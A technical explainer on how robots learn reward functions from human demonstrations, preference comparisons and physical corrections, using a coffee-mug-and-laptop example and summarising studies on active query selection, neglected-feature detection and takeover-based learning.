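This method can fail when there are very few demonstrations. If all five had followed route A, larger weights would always fit better, so they would grow without limit unless the engineer capped them. The Bayesian calculation with a fixed β would give the top row a belief of 0.85 and the second 0.15, which is a more sensible conclusion from five recordings.

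A real arm has far more than three possible routes, so the robot estimates the sum in the Boltzmann formula from a sample of trajectories.

### When the laptop is always beside the person

Now suppose the laptop is always right next to the person. Any route that keeps the mug far from one also keeps it far from the other. A wide route scores 0.8 for both distances and a direct route scores 0.2 for both. The robot considers two rewards, "avoid the person" and "avoid the laptop", and the person demonstrates the wide route ten times.

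| | Avoid the person | Avoid the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the wide route when the two are side by side | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Belief after ten such demonstrations | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of passing near the laptop once the person has moved away from it | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Belief after one demonstration of that | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Both rewards fit every demonstration equally well, so the belief stays at 0.50, and a hundred more demonstrations of the same layout wouldn't change it. Any mixture of the two rewards fits equally well, because the demonstrations constrain only the sum of the two weights.

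The uncertainty does no harm until the person moves to the other end of the table and the robot has to pass near either the laptop or the person. One reward scores the route past the laptop at 0.8 and the route past the person at 0.2, and the other reward reverses these scores. A planner that averages over the belief scores the two routes equally and may take the hot coffee past the person's elbow.

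A single demonstration in the new layout nearly settles the question. A comparison could do the same if its two clips show the laptop and the person apart. Behaviour cloning has the same problem, but it is harder to spot. A policy trained on the ten recordings may be steering by the laptop alone, and it has no table of beliefs to show that the recordings gave no evidence favouring the person over the laptop.

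### Finding out what the demonstrations left out

A demonstration can also leave open how the robot should treat a feature because the person wasn't attending to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes a way for the robot to notice this. A feature tends to vary little between demonstrations when the person is attending to it, and widely when they aren't. If the mug stays level in all ten demonstrations but passes the laptop at distances from 5 to 40 cm, the person probably wasn't attending to its distance from the laptop.

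A spread that is large for tilt might be normal for distance, so the robot needs a baseline for each feature. Before meeting the person, it simulates demonstrators for each subset of features a person might attend to, and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they ignore it. With four features, there are 16 possible sets of neglected features, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to find the set that best fits the spreads it has observed. If a feature's observed spread is six times as likely under neglect as under attention, and the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person neglected it is 6/7, or about 0.86.

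A feature can also vary because it doesn't matter. The method therefore first uses a language model to identify which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. In a simulation where an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker were also on the table, this filter kept the robot from asking about those objects.

The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about, using a template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that focus on that feature. When it fits the reward, it gives each feature a high rationality coefficient in the demonstrations where the person was presumably attending to that feature, and a low one in the others. As a result, the robot learns about tilt, height and distance from the person mainly from the early demonstrations, and about distance to the laptop mainly from the new ones.

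In simulation, the method started from ten demonstrations and added up to five more. When the neglected feature was the mug's tilt, the person or the laptop, it recovered the true reward faster than requests about randomly chosen features did. There was little to gain when the neglected feature was height above the table, because demonstrators who attended to the other three features often kept the mug low anyway.

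Twelve people then guided a real arm by hand in three conditions. In the first, the robot asked for demonstrations without comment. In the second, it first showed how it would carry the mug, and in the third, it named the neglected feature. Each person gave three demonstrations of each of two tasks in every condition. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward among the test trajectories. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016 (p < 0.001 for both differences).

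That gain is small, and most of it seems to come from the weighting. Without the weights, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the explanation lowered the score by 0.017, much like the other demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So the explanation mainly helped by letting the robot assume what people were attending to. It had less effect on how they handled the feature in question. Average clearance from the person was 0.418 with the explanation and 0.412 without any comment.

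This may be partly because people understood the request in different ways. Some took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than before. Others stayed as far away as they could. In the task about distance from the person, the spread between participants rose from 0.022 without the explanation to 0.099 with it. A request such as "show me the closest you would let the mug pass" might have avoided this.

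The explanations didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five the robot's own attempt and two the request without comment. Several said it was easier to fix a path they could see. The experiment didn't test the detection step with people, because the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would probably miss the laptop beside the person. A demonstrator who reliably avoids one also keeps a steady distance from the other, so the demonstrator appears to have paid attention to both. The method treats the spread of each feature as independent, though Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice. The method is good for finding what the demonstrator neglected, but a robot also needs to check which features never varied independently in its demonstrations.

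### Which demonstrations to collect

If the person is willing to give only five demonstrations, the ambiguity example suggests moving the laptop, the person and the starting point between them. The robot will usually learn more about the reward this way than from five carries across the same table. Variety can also help copying, since Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough, even when the arm isn't stable by itself.

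Repeating a demonstration is still somewhat useful, because the robot can't tell from one recording how much a feature varies. In the study with the real arm, a demonstration took about 16 seconds, so ten would take under three minutes plus resets. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend teaching a task someone wants done every day. None of these studies compared demonstrations spread over many scenes with the same number repeated in one scene, so the best balance is a matter of judgement.

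Consistency also matters, because a policy that minimises squared error and gives one answer per state will average conflicting demonstrations. If one member of a household carries the mug 20 cm to the left of the laptop and another carries it 20 cm to the right, the average path goes straight over the laptop. Policies that can represent several distinct strategies, such as the diffusion models now common in robotics, can avoid this. They don't help with inferring a reward if the two people want different things, because a single set of weights will describe neither person's preferences. The detection method above would also misclassify their disagreement as neglect. With few demonstrations, it is simpler to have one person do all the teaching and keep to one side of the laptop unless the layout requires otherwise.

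Most owners won't know any of this. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) tested what untrained teachers can do, with 34 people who taught a simulated racing car. Half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. The other half could also type instructions such as "slow down before turns". A language model turned these instructions into a small program that linked features to actions, for instance by comparing the current speed with a desired speed. The demonstrations then set the numbers in the program. Participants in both groups decided for themselves when to stop teaching.

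The two groups' cars were about equally fast on the track used for teaching. The group with instructions used an average of 5,455 recorded examples, against 9,699 for the other group (p = 0.020). These must be time steps rather than whole drives, and at the simulator's 25 steps a second they amount to about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving. The instructed group's cars also had higher average speeds on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and with random disturbances to the controls. The differences were 8 to 11 points on a scale where typical scores were around 50. All three were significant after correction for multiple tests, but only narrowly (p between 0.03 and 0.05).

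The instructions seem to have helped by specifying which features the learner should use, which kept it from picking up accidental patterns in a small set of recordings. When Zhu and colleagues let the language model write the program without instructions from the person, the cars did worse. Typing instructions didn't save people time overall. Sessions averaged 36 minutes with instructions and 28 without, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The car also can't do better than the demonstrations, so if someone types "go fast" while driving slowly, it learns that their speed is fast.

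A coffee-carrying arm would be much harder to teach. The car received exact measurements of the track, whereas a robot in a kitchen would have to work out where the mug and the laptop are from camera images. People could also practise and crash as often as they liked.

The study also suggests that people are poor judges of when they have taught enough. Those who gave instructions rated their cars more highly on the familiar track than the other group did. Their cars were also better on new tracks, but the two groups' expectations for those tracks didn't differ significantly. Similarly, someone who has watched a robot carry coffee safely past a laptop ten times may not know what it will do when the laptop moves.

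## Choosing the next comparison to show

A person can compare two clips in a few seconds, but a badly chosen pair teaches the robot almost nothing. If both clips show the mug taking nearly the same path, either answer leaves the belief about where it was. *Active preference learning* tries to avoid such questions by estimating in advance how much each one would teach. The robot repeats four steps:

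1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the current belief.
2. For each candidate pair of trajectories, work out how likely each answer would be under each sampled reward function, and turn these chances into a score.
3. Show the person the pair with the highest score.
4. Update the belief with the answer, then start again.

The candidate comparisons often come from a set prepared in advance. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) precomputed the features of 500,000 random pairs, so the robot only had to search the list to choose a question. It plans just one question at a time, because finding the best sequence of questions, where each may depend on earlier answers, is computationally intractable in general.

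### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues (2017) scored questions by *volume removal*, which measures how much of the belief an answer should rule out. The robot multiplies each old probability by the chance of the answer it received, and the volume removed is 1 minus the sum of these products. In the first mug comparison, the products added up to 0.50, so the answer removed half of the belief before the robot rescaled it.

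Before asking, the robot can only predict the answer. If b(w) is the current probability of reward function w, the predicted chance of answer q is

P(q) = Σ b(w) × P(q | w), with the sum over the candidate reward functions w

Answer q would remove 1 − P(q), so the expected amount removed is

volume removal = Σ P(q) × [1 − P(q)] = 1 − Σ P(q)², with the sum over the possible answers q

A pair of clips reaches the highest possible value, 0.5, when the robot thinks both answers are equally likely. One reason to choose such pairs is that the best way to guess a number is to keep halving the range. But an answer can be hard to predict either because the robot does not know what the person wants or because the person has no real preference between the clips and would have to guess.

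Suppose the robot has four candidate reward functions, all equally likely. Two prioritize distance from the person, and two prioritize distance from the laptop. In each group, one function also includes tilt and the other doesn't. In pair A, the robot stays farther from the person in the first clip and farther from the laptop in the second. In pair B, the two clips are almost identical.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
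|---|---|---|
| Chance of "first" under the four reward functions | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Robot's prediction for "first" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Information gain | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

Both pairs score 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5 for volume removal, although pair B can't teach the robot anything. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same trajectory twice always earns the highest possible score, so a robot that followed the rule perfectly might ask someone to compare a clip with itself. Volume removal has still worked in practice, but it often produces pairs that people can hardly tell apart.

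### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019), by several of the same researchers, replaced volume removal with *information gain*, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty from one answer:

information gain = H(b) − Σ P(q) × H(b after answer q)

H is the uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over a list of probabilities p. Four equally likely reward functions give 2 bits. If the person answers "first" to pair A, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which give 1.47 bits. The answer "second" swaps the high and low probabilities, so the gain is 0.53 bits either way. After either answer to pair B, all four probabilities are still 0.25, so the gain is zero.

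The same quantity can be written in terms of the answer instead of the belief:

information gain = H(answer as the robot predicts it) − average H(answer given the person's reward)

For both pairs the first term is 1 bit, because the robot considers the answers "first" and "second" equally likely. The second term is the person's uncertainty about which clip to choose. In pair A the person picks one clip with probability 0.9, so this term is 0.47 bits, and subtracting it from the first leaves 0.53 bits. In pair B the person chooses at random, so the second term is also 1 bit and the difference is zero.

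This is why information gain tends to produce questions that people find easier, without a separate rule favouring them. The robot learns nothing from a question the person can only guess at. Information gain also doesn't favour a question just because it is easy. If one clip shows the mug level and the other shows it upside down, people with any of the four rewards might pick the first with probability 0.9. Volume removal still gives this pair 0.18, but the pair's information gain is zero because the answer doesn't help the robot tell the four rewards apart.

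The benefit depends on the robot's assumptions about people. Suppose a self-driving car is learning how fast its passenger likes to merge, and every speed from 20 to 30 miles an hour seems equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a naive system would split the range by asking the passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1, which no passenger could tell apart. Information gain avoids that question only if the rationality coefficient, β, reflects how poorly people judge small differences. If an engineer sets β far too high, the system will assume the passenger can tell the two speeds apart and ask anyway.

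### Tests of the two rules with people

Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people answer questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people answer questions about a real arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, though this difference was significant only in the two simulated tasks. In those tasks, they preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

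Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when questions were chosen by information gain rather than volume removal, especially early on, and the robot learned faster in all four simulated tasks. The study with people didn't include random questions, so the results don't show how either method would compare with them.

Offering a third answer, "about equal", also helps. The model then includes a smallest noticeable difference δ:

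P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)]))

When δ is 1 and two clips have equal reward, the person picks each clip with probability 0.27 and says "about equal" with probability 0.46. With the "about equal" option, identical clips no longer get the top score under volume removal. Volume removal's results improved a lot in simulation, but learning was still faster with information gain.

### Starting from demonstrations

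A robot that starts with no idea what the person wants has to spend its first comparisons finding out roughly which features matter. One demonstration can supply much of that. Bıyık and colleagues use demonstrations to set the initial belief:

b₀(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(β_D × w · Σ Φ(ξ)), with the sum over the demonstrations ξ

β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations, which may differ from the one for comparisons. (This form leaves out the denominator of the full Boltzmann formula, which saves a lot of computing.) The robot then asks comparisons chosen against this belief.

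In simulation, one demonstration plus ten comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with an arm. More demonstrations didn't always help. For the arm, three gave worse results than one, which the researchers attribute to poor demonstrations that made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

The order of demonstrations and questions also matters, at least in principle. An unprompted demonstration gives the robot the same information whenever it comes, but the robot can choose a better question after seeing it. Bıyık and colleagues present this as a proof that demonstrations should come first. The argument is clear for a single question but less secure for a long series, because a robot that plans one question at a time may not choose the best series, whether or not it starts with a demonstration. In their simulations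 of four tasks, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

They also tested the combination on 15 people, who taught a real arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. One method learned from five demonstrations, and the other from one demonstration and 15 comparisons that the robot chose by volume removal. When the researchers rearranged the scene, people rated the second method better at the task and said they would rather use it again (p < 0.05 for both). Some robots trained only on demonstrations weighted avoiding the block so heavily that they never reached for the goal. Part of the difference may come from the controls, since people demonstrated with a keyboard, which many found difficult. They might give better demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand.

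People didn't find the combined method significantly easier (p = 0.297). Several complained that the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question. Over 15 questions, that is about 11 minutes of waiting, far longer than most people would need to answer them.

### Asking in batches

Choosing several questions at once and letting the person answer them together can reduce the waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh developed a batch method for volume removal in 2018. It also works with information gain because it needs only a belief and a score for each question.

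A batch method has to choose questions that differ from one another as well as score highly, because the highest-scoring questions may all ask the same thing. In the four-reward example, pair A is worth 0.53 bits, but a second answer to the same pair would add only 0.21, for a total of 0.74. Suppose the clips in another pair, C, differ only in tilt, and the two rewards that depend on tilt give the first clip a probability of 0.9 while the other two give it 0.1. Pair C is also worth 0.53 bits. None of that information overlaps with pair A's, so A and C together are worth 1.06 bits.

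When questions are chosen in batches, the earlier answers in a batch can't be used to choose the later questions. If the first two answers show that the person cares only about the laptop, the remaining three questions may be about things that no longer matter. For a mug task with ten questions, two or three batches seem a reasonable compromise, although faster computation would remove most of the need for them.

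### Correcting the belief before asking

A less obvious problem with starting from demonstrations is that they can leave the robot confident about something it has got wrong. Information gain then gives low scores to questions about that mistake, because it scores questions by the robot's uncertainty.

Suppose the demonstrator wasn't paying attention to how close the mug came to their elbow, and the robot is now 95% sure that they don't mind it being close. Asked to compare two paths that differ in clearance, they would choose the wider one with probability 0.9 if they do mind and 0.1 if they don't. If the robot were evenly split, it would expect to gain 0.53 bits of information from this question. At 95% it expects to gain only 0.12 bits, so it will probably ask about something else. If it does ask about clearance and the person picks the wider path, the probability that they mind rises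 only to 0.32, whereas from an even split it would have risen to 0.90.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues correct the belief before the first comparison. They approximate it with a bell-shaped distribution over the weights and sort the features into three groups, using the detection method they developed for demonstrations:

- For features the demonstrator attended to, the robot keeps what it learned.
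- For underspecified features, it discards what it learned and treats every weight as equally plausible.
- For features that don't matter to the task, such as distance from an apple on the table, it pulls the weight towards zero. The pull is stronger when a language model more consistently judges the feature irrelevant.

Since the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the underspecified features, ordinary information gain now picks questions about them.

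Merker and colleagues simulated the coffee task and a similar one in which an arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove. Each task had four relevant features, and the simulated demonstrator neglected one or two of them. They scored each method by the true reward of the trajectories that the robot ranked highest. Averaged over all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the corrected belief beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task. Aiming the questions at the underspecified features without correcting the belief worked less well, as did correcting only the irrelevant features. This suggests that much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence.

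The correction can also discard good evidence. When the detection step wrongly marked a well-taught feature as underspecified, the robot started out worse and needed several answers to recover.

#### Telling the person what to look at

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. It then interprets each answer as if the person had considered only that feature. In simulation, with the corrected belief and one underspecified feature, these explanations helped at first, but performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. With two underspecified features, the explanations made little difference. With the standard, uncorrected belief, the robot eventually performed worse with explanations than without them.

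The decline comes from asking about one feature for too long. If every question is about the laptop, the answers keep increasing the weight on distance from the laptop. But the weight vector has a maximum length of 1, so the other weights have to shrink. If the laptop's weight reaches 0.9, the person's can be at most √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44, even if the demonstrations had correctly shown that the person matters more. The answers can't correct this because none of the questions involved a trade-off between the two. A robot could avoid the problem by asking about other features once it has roughly learned the neglected feature's weight, but Merker and colleagues leave that to future work.

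The 12 people in the study answered comparisons under four conditions, with the corrected belief, with explanations, with both and with neither. Both additions improved reward recovery (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Each alone improved recovery by about the same amount. People also found the questions easier and their purpose clearer when the robot explained them.

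Participants didn't clearly favour the explanations, though. Their overall rankings of the four conditions didn't differ significantly (p = 0.231). One person didn't know how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked weighing all the features. These comments fit the problem in the simulations, where the robot learned nothing about trade-offs from answers about one feature.

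The study gives good evidence that the two additions help when the robot knows which feature the demonstrator neglected. It didn't test the whole system, because the researchers simulated the demonstrations and supplied the correct neglected feature. They also told participants what the robot should care about and showed them examples of good behaviour. Someone teaching their own robot would have to work out what they wanted while answering.

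### Changing the table as well as the path

When the laptop is right beside the person, no pair of clips can show whether the laptop or the person matters, so the robot has to simulate a different layout.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with two nested searches. The inner search samples reward functions from the belief, keeps a varied selection, and plans the best trajectory under each. It then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. The outer search changes the scene and repeats the inner search. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far to decide which layout to try next. In one test task, similar to the mug example, an arm carries coffee over a table that holds a laptop, a phone, fruit and other objects.

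The paper measures accuracy by the correlation between the learned reward and the true one, where 1 is perfect. With ten simulated users, the method passed 0.95 on the coffee task within ten questions and ended at 0.98. It did worse when the researchers removed either search.

Twenty-five people answered six questions per task under each of three methods. On the coffee task, CRED's median correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.75 for random trajectories in random layouts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a second task, where a delivery robot chose between different road surfaces, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, and the difference was significant. People also rated CRED's questions as easier, with a median of 6.0 out of 7 against 4.5 for the random ones.

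The ratings may reflect how the method builds its pairs. Each clip shows the best trajectory for some plausible preference, so the person sees two sensible plans with different aims. Random trajectories wander, and it can be hard to tell what goal either one serves. The main drawback is computing time, since every question requires planning many trajectories in many layouts.

Someone at home could realistically answer six questions. But the participants in this study also followed instructions about what to prefer, and the coffee task had no feature for distance from a person. Moving objects in an imagined scene assumes that preferences stay the same when the layout changes. Someone might want the mug kept away from a laptop next to them but not mind it passing over a closed one on a shelf. The robot then needs another feature, which choosing better scenes won't provide.

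### Why the clips are often simulated

The robot has to use simulation to show comparisons set in imagined layouts. It often uses simulation for ordinary comparisons too, because running arbitrary trajectories near a person is unsafe. For example, to learn how much clearance someone wants, the robot may need to show them a trajectory that leaves too little.

A safety filter is a poor substitute, because the reward has to be learned from bad options too. A reward model that rarely sees failures can score them as progress. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three models that score robot videos, and all three kept raising their scores while a robot knocked a container's lid into a bowl the robot had been instructed to avoid.

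Simulation may also fail to convey everything that matters. A 15 cm gap that looks generous in a clip can feel uncomfortably small beside a moving arm. It would make sense to settle the rough trade-offs in simulation, then have the real robot run a path that already seems safe, carrying an empty mug.

### When the reward is a neural network

So far the reward has been a weighted sum of a few features, and a sample of weight vectors represents the belief well. A neural network can learn rewards that such a sum can't express, but then the belief has to cover thousands of weights. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A table of how uncertain each of these weights is and how they vary together would have almost 17 million entries.

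Earlier systems therefore approximated the uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained several reward networks on people's comparisons and asked about pairs on which the networks disagreed. PEBBLE (2021) also used disagreement, and tested choosing pairs whose predicted answer was closest to 50–50. Disagreement is only a rough guide, because networks trained on the same few answers can all make the same mistake. Choosing near-even pairs has the same flaw as volume removal, since it can't distinguish an informative question from a pair the person finds equally good.

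Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues say in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (2023) that neural rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. They instead use a Gaussian process, which can represent curved relationships between features and reward and track its uncertainty. It suits tasks with only a few features. In their mini-golf example, a Gaussian process can describe any ranking of eight targets from just the speed and angle of the shot, whereas a weighted sum might need a separate feature for each target.

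Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep the neural network but restrict where it can move. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on some initial answers and records how its weights change. From this it finds 200 directions that account for most of the change. It then writes the full set of weights θ as

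θ = A z + θ₀

where θ₀ is the result of the initial training, A holds the 200 directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers that says how far to move along each one. The belief now covers only z, and its table of uncertainties has 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. This is a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity, and it uses only the newest answer, so the robot doesn't have to retrain on everything it has seen. To score a question, the method draws 100 versions of z, turns each into a network and calculates the information gain.

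Over 12 simulated tasks with 60 questions each, PreferenceEKF predicted new answers at least as well as four other methods for estimating uncertainty. It also trained about five times faster than a group of separate networks. The answers in these tests came from a formula, and 60 questions is a lot for one household task. When the labels came from many different people, none of the methods predicted them well. PreferenceEKF assumes a single set of preferences, so it isn't designed for people who disagree, even within one household.

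Choosing clips is harder when the policy and the reward are being learned at the same time. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many systems ask about old clips that no longer resemble what the robot does. If the arm stopped dragging the mug along the table an hour ago, another question about dragging helps little. The paper's method, PoLiCER, favours clips that the current policy is likely to produce.

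Showing only slight variations on the robot's current best behaviour can narrow the feedback too much. In the CRED simulations, a method that did this stalled at an accuracy of about 0.6. Heo and colleagues found that a reward model can overfit to early answers about a narrow range of behaviour, so their method, PoLiCER, resets parts of the learner from time to time. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier methods on walking and manipulation tasks.

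### When random questions do as well

Choosing questions carefully helps most when informative pairs are rare. If one pair in three would settle how close the mug may come to the laptop, a robot that picks at random will probably find one within a few questions. If only one in 50 would, the robot has an 18% chance of finding one in ten questions.

Merker and colleagues saw both situations when a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. Their trajectories pointed the knife in many directions, so plenty of pairs could teach the robot not to point it at the cat. After ten questions on that feature, random choice produced paths that looked much like those of the best method. Few trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, and here the choice of questions mattered more. But the paths from standard information gain looked no better than those from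 random choice. With either method, the arm brought the knife too close to the cat or the stove, whichever the demonstrations had neglected. Only the methods with a corrected belief kept it away.

In the delivery task of Tung and colleagues, random trajectories in random layouts were also competitive in simulation. These trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, so they covered a wide range of features. They did worse with real people, who found them harder to judge.

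When the reward model is a neural network, choosing questions with a poor scoring rule can be worse than choosing them at random. Zhou and Biyik compared three rules, which favored information gain, disagreement or uncertain predictions. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice for all five ways of estimating uncertainty. An engineer who adds active questions to a neural reward model should therefore include random questions as a baseline, because the extra computing may not improve the results.

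## Learning from corrections and takeovers

A person who sees a robot arm swinging coffee towards their laptop can push the arm aside, or take the controls and steer it around the laptop, without waiting for the robot to ask a question. The robot learns from either response about what it is doing at that moment, which questions about prepared clips may never cover. But a push changes several things about a trajectory at once, and the robot has to infer which of them the person cared about.

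### From a push to new weights

An arm with an ordinary compliant controller gives way when someone pushes it, then returns to its planned path. If the path runs too close to the person, they have to push again on every run. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, had the robot treat the push as evidence about the reward. The robot bends the rest of its planned trajectory smoothly in the direction of the push, compares the features of the bent trajectory with those of the plan, and changes the weights:

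new w = old w + α × [Φ(pushed trajectory) − Φ(planned trajectory)]

The number α sets how far one push can move the weights. The robot replans with the new weights while it is still moving. The formula resembles the maximum-entropy update for demonstrations, except that it uses the robot's own plan instead of the average that the model predicts.

Suppose the person pushes the arm away from themselves. The push also brings the mug slightly closer to the laptop and tips it a little. With α at 1, the update looks like this:

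| | Distance from person | Distance from laptop | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned trajectory | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Pushed trajectory | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Change | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Weights before the push | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Weights after, if all three change | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weights after, if only one changes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The person only wanted more room, but the full update also halved the weight on keeping the mug upright, because their hand happened to tip it. The robot might next have to choose between a tilted route that scores 0.8 for distance from the person and 0.5 for uprightness, and a level route that scores 0.6 and 0.9, with the laptop equally far from both. Under the full update, the tilted route scores 0.58 on these two features and the level route 0.54, so the robot tilts the coffee. The person then has to push again to undo what the robot learned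 from the first push.

Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018). The robot assumes each push was meant to correct a single feature, so it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. With this update, the robot in the example scores the level route at 0.72 and the tilted one at 0.68. In their user study, people taught the robot better this way than with the full update, especially when the task required correcting more than one feature.

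The assumption can fail too. Someone who wants the mug further away and lower has to push twice. If a push accidentally changes another feature more than the intended one, the robot updates the wrong weight. Which weight it updates also depends on how the engineer scaled the features, since a change of 0.3 in distance has to be comparable with a change of 0.3 in tilt. If the person pushed the arm to protect a glass of water for which the robot has no feature, the robot will infer the wrong preference under either rule.

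### From expert labels to takeovers

A robot that runs a copied policy has no weights on features to change, so the person has to supply actions instead. The DAgger procedure collects them in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have an expert give the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

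This limits compounding errors, but step 3 is awkward for a person, who has to supply arm movements for a hundred recorded moments without feeling the arm respond. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019; HG means "human-gated"), the person watches the robot, takes control when they think it necessary, and hands control back. The policy then trains to copy what they did during the takeovers.

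Suppose the arm carries the mug for eight seconds, the person takes over for two, and the robot finishes the job. At ten steps a second, HG-DAgger learns only from the 20 steps of the takeover. But the takeover also shows that the person rejected whatever the robot was about to do during those two seconds. For the eight seconds before, they watched without stepping in, which suggests that the robot's behaviour was at least tolerable. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses both facts as constraints on the robot's estimates of how good its actions were.

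People can tolerate behaviour they don't like, though. The person may have been growing more worried throughout the eight seconds, which would make the last seconds worse than the first.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

Wang compared four assumptions about what a correction implies. In the study, 120 participants supervised a seven-jointed arm as it picked up and placed objects, and could stop it at any time to correct it. For each assumption, Wang turned the corrections into pairs of pieces of behaviour, one of which the person was assumed to prefer. A small neural network then learned to give the preferred behaviour a higher value.

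The first test used the network's values to locate the person's goal on a grid of one-centimetre squares. The score measures the mismatch with the true goal, so zero is perfect. In the second test, another network used the recent history of the values to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in.

| Assumption behind the pairs | Goal mismatch | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected course was better on average than the plan it replaced | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
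| The corrected course was better at each of 30 matched points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| The robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| The robot's behaviour improved to a peak, then got worse | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

These figures come from the runs Wang used to choose the settings. How people corrected the robot was the best guide to their goal, provided the comparison was made point by point. The timing of their interventions was the best guide to when they would correct it again. Weighted sums of features did much worse than neural networks and had a goal mismatch of 1.574 for the point-by-point pairs.

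Wang then combined the point-by-point pairs with the steady-decline pairs by training a separate value function on each. The combination had the lowest goal mismatch, but its lead over either kind of pair alone wasn't statistically significant. On timing, the steady-decline pairs alone did slightly better than the combination. Results were mostly similar for people the networks had never seen, which is useful for a robot with a new owner.

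These results show that the pairs are useful, but not that people's opinions really fall step by step. The training rewarded the network for values that pointed to the known goal, whether or not anyone would have agreed with those values along the way. Shuffling the order of the values made the timing predictions worse for every method except the point-by-point one, so order seems to carry information. The timing test was also easier than real use, because every run ended in a correction and the network was given the true goal. A robot at home would first have to predict whether a correction was coming.

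Other evidence suggests that both kinds of assumption are only roughly true. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) analysed takeovers by eight people supervising a simulated arm on three tasks in *Q-OIL*. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not someone stepped in. People took over when progress had plateaued or declined for a while. Their takeovers were worse than ordinary demonstrations and did not consistently bring the task closer to success. This casts doubt on the assumption that a correction is better than the robot's plan at every point. For example, if someone backs the mug away from the laptop before going round it, the mug is further from the goal for a second or so than it would have been under the robot's plan.

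Timing also depends on how competent the robot appears. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their own earlier finding that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. A robot that treats every early correction as a sign of serious error would misjudge those people. In the new experiments, timing helped the robot guess the goal from the first movement of a correction, but added little when the robot had to infer the goal precisely. For the mug, timing might therefore help the arm yield in the right direction at once, but the person would still have to show it where to stop.

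### Stepping in before the error

With HG-DAgger, the person has to guess what the robot will do next. In PHIL, the method from *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path as coloured dots in the real workspace. The policy plans 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of movement, at a time and replans every half second. If the dots lead somewhere bad, the operator holds a trigger and steers the arm with a hand controller.

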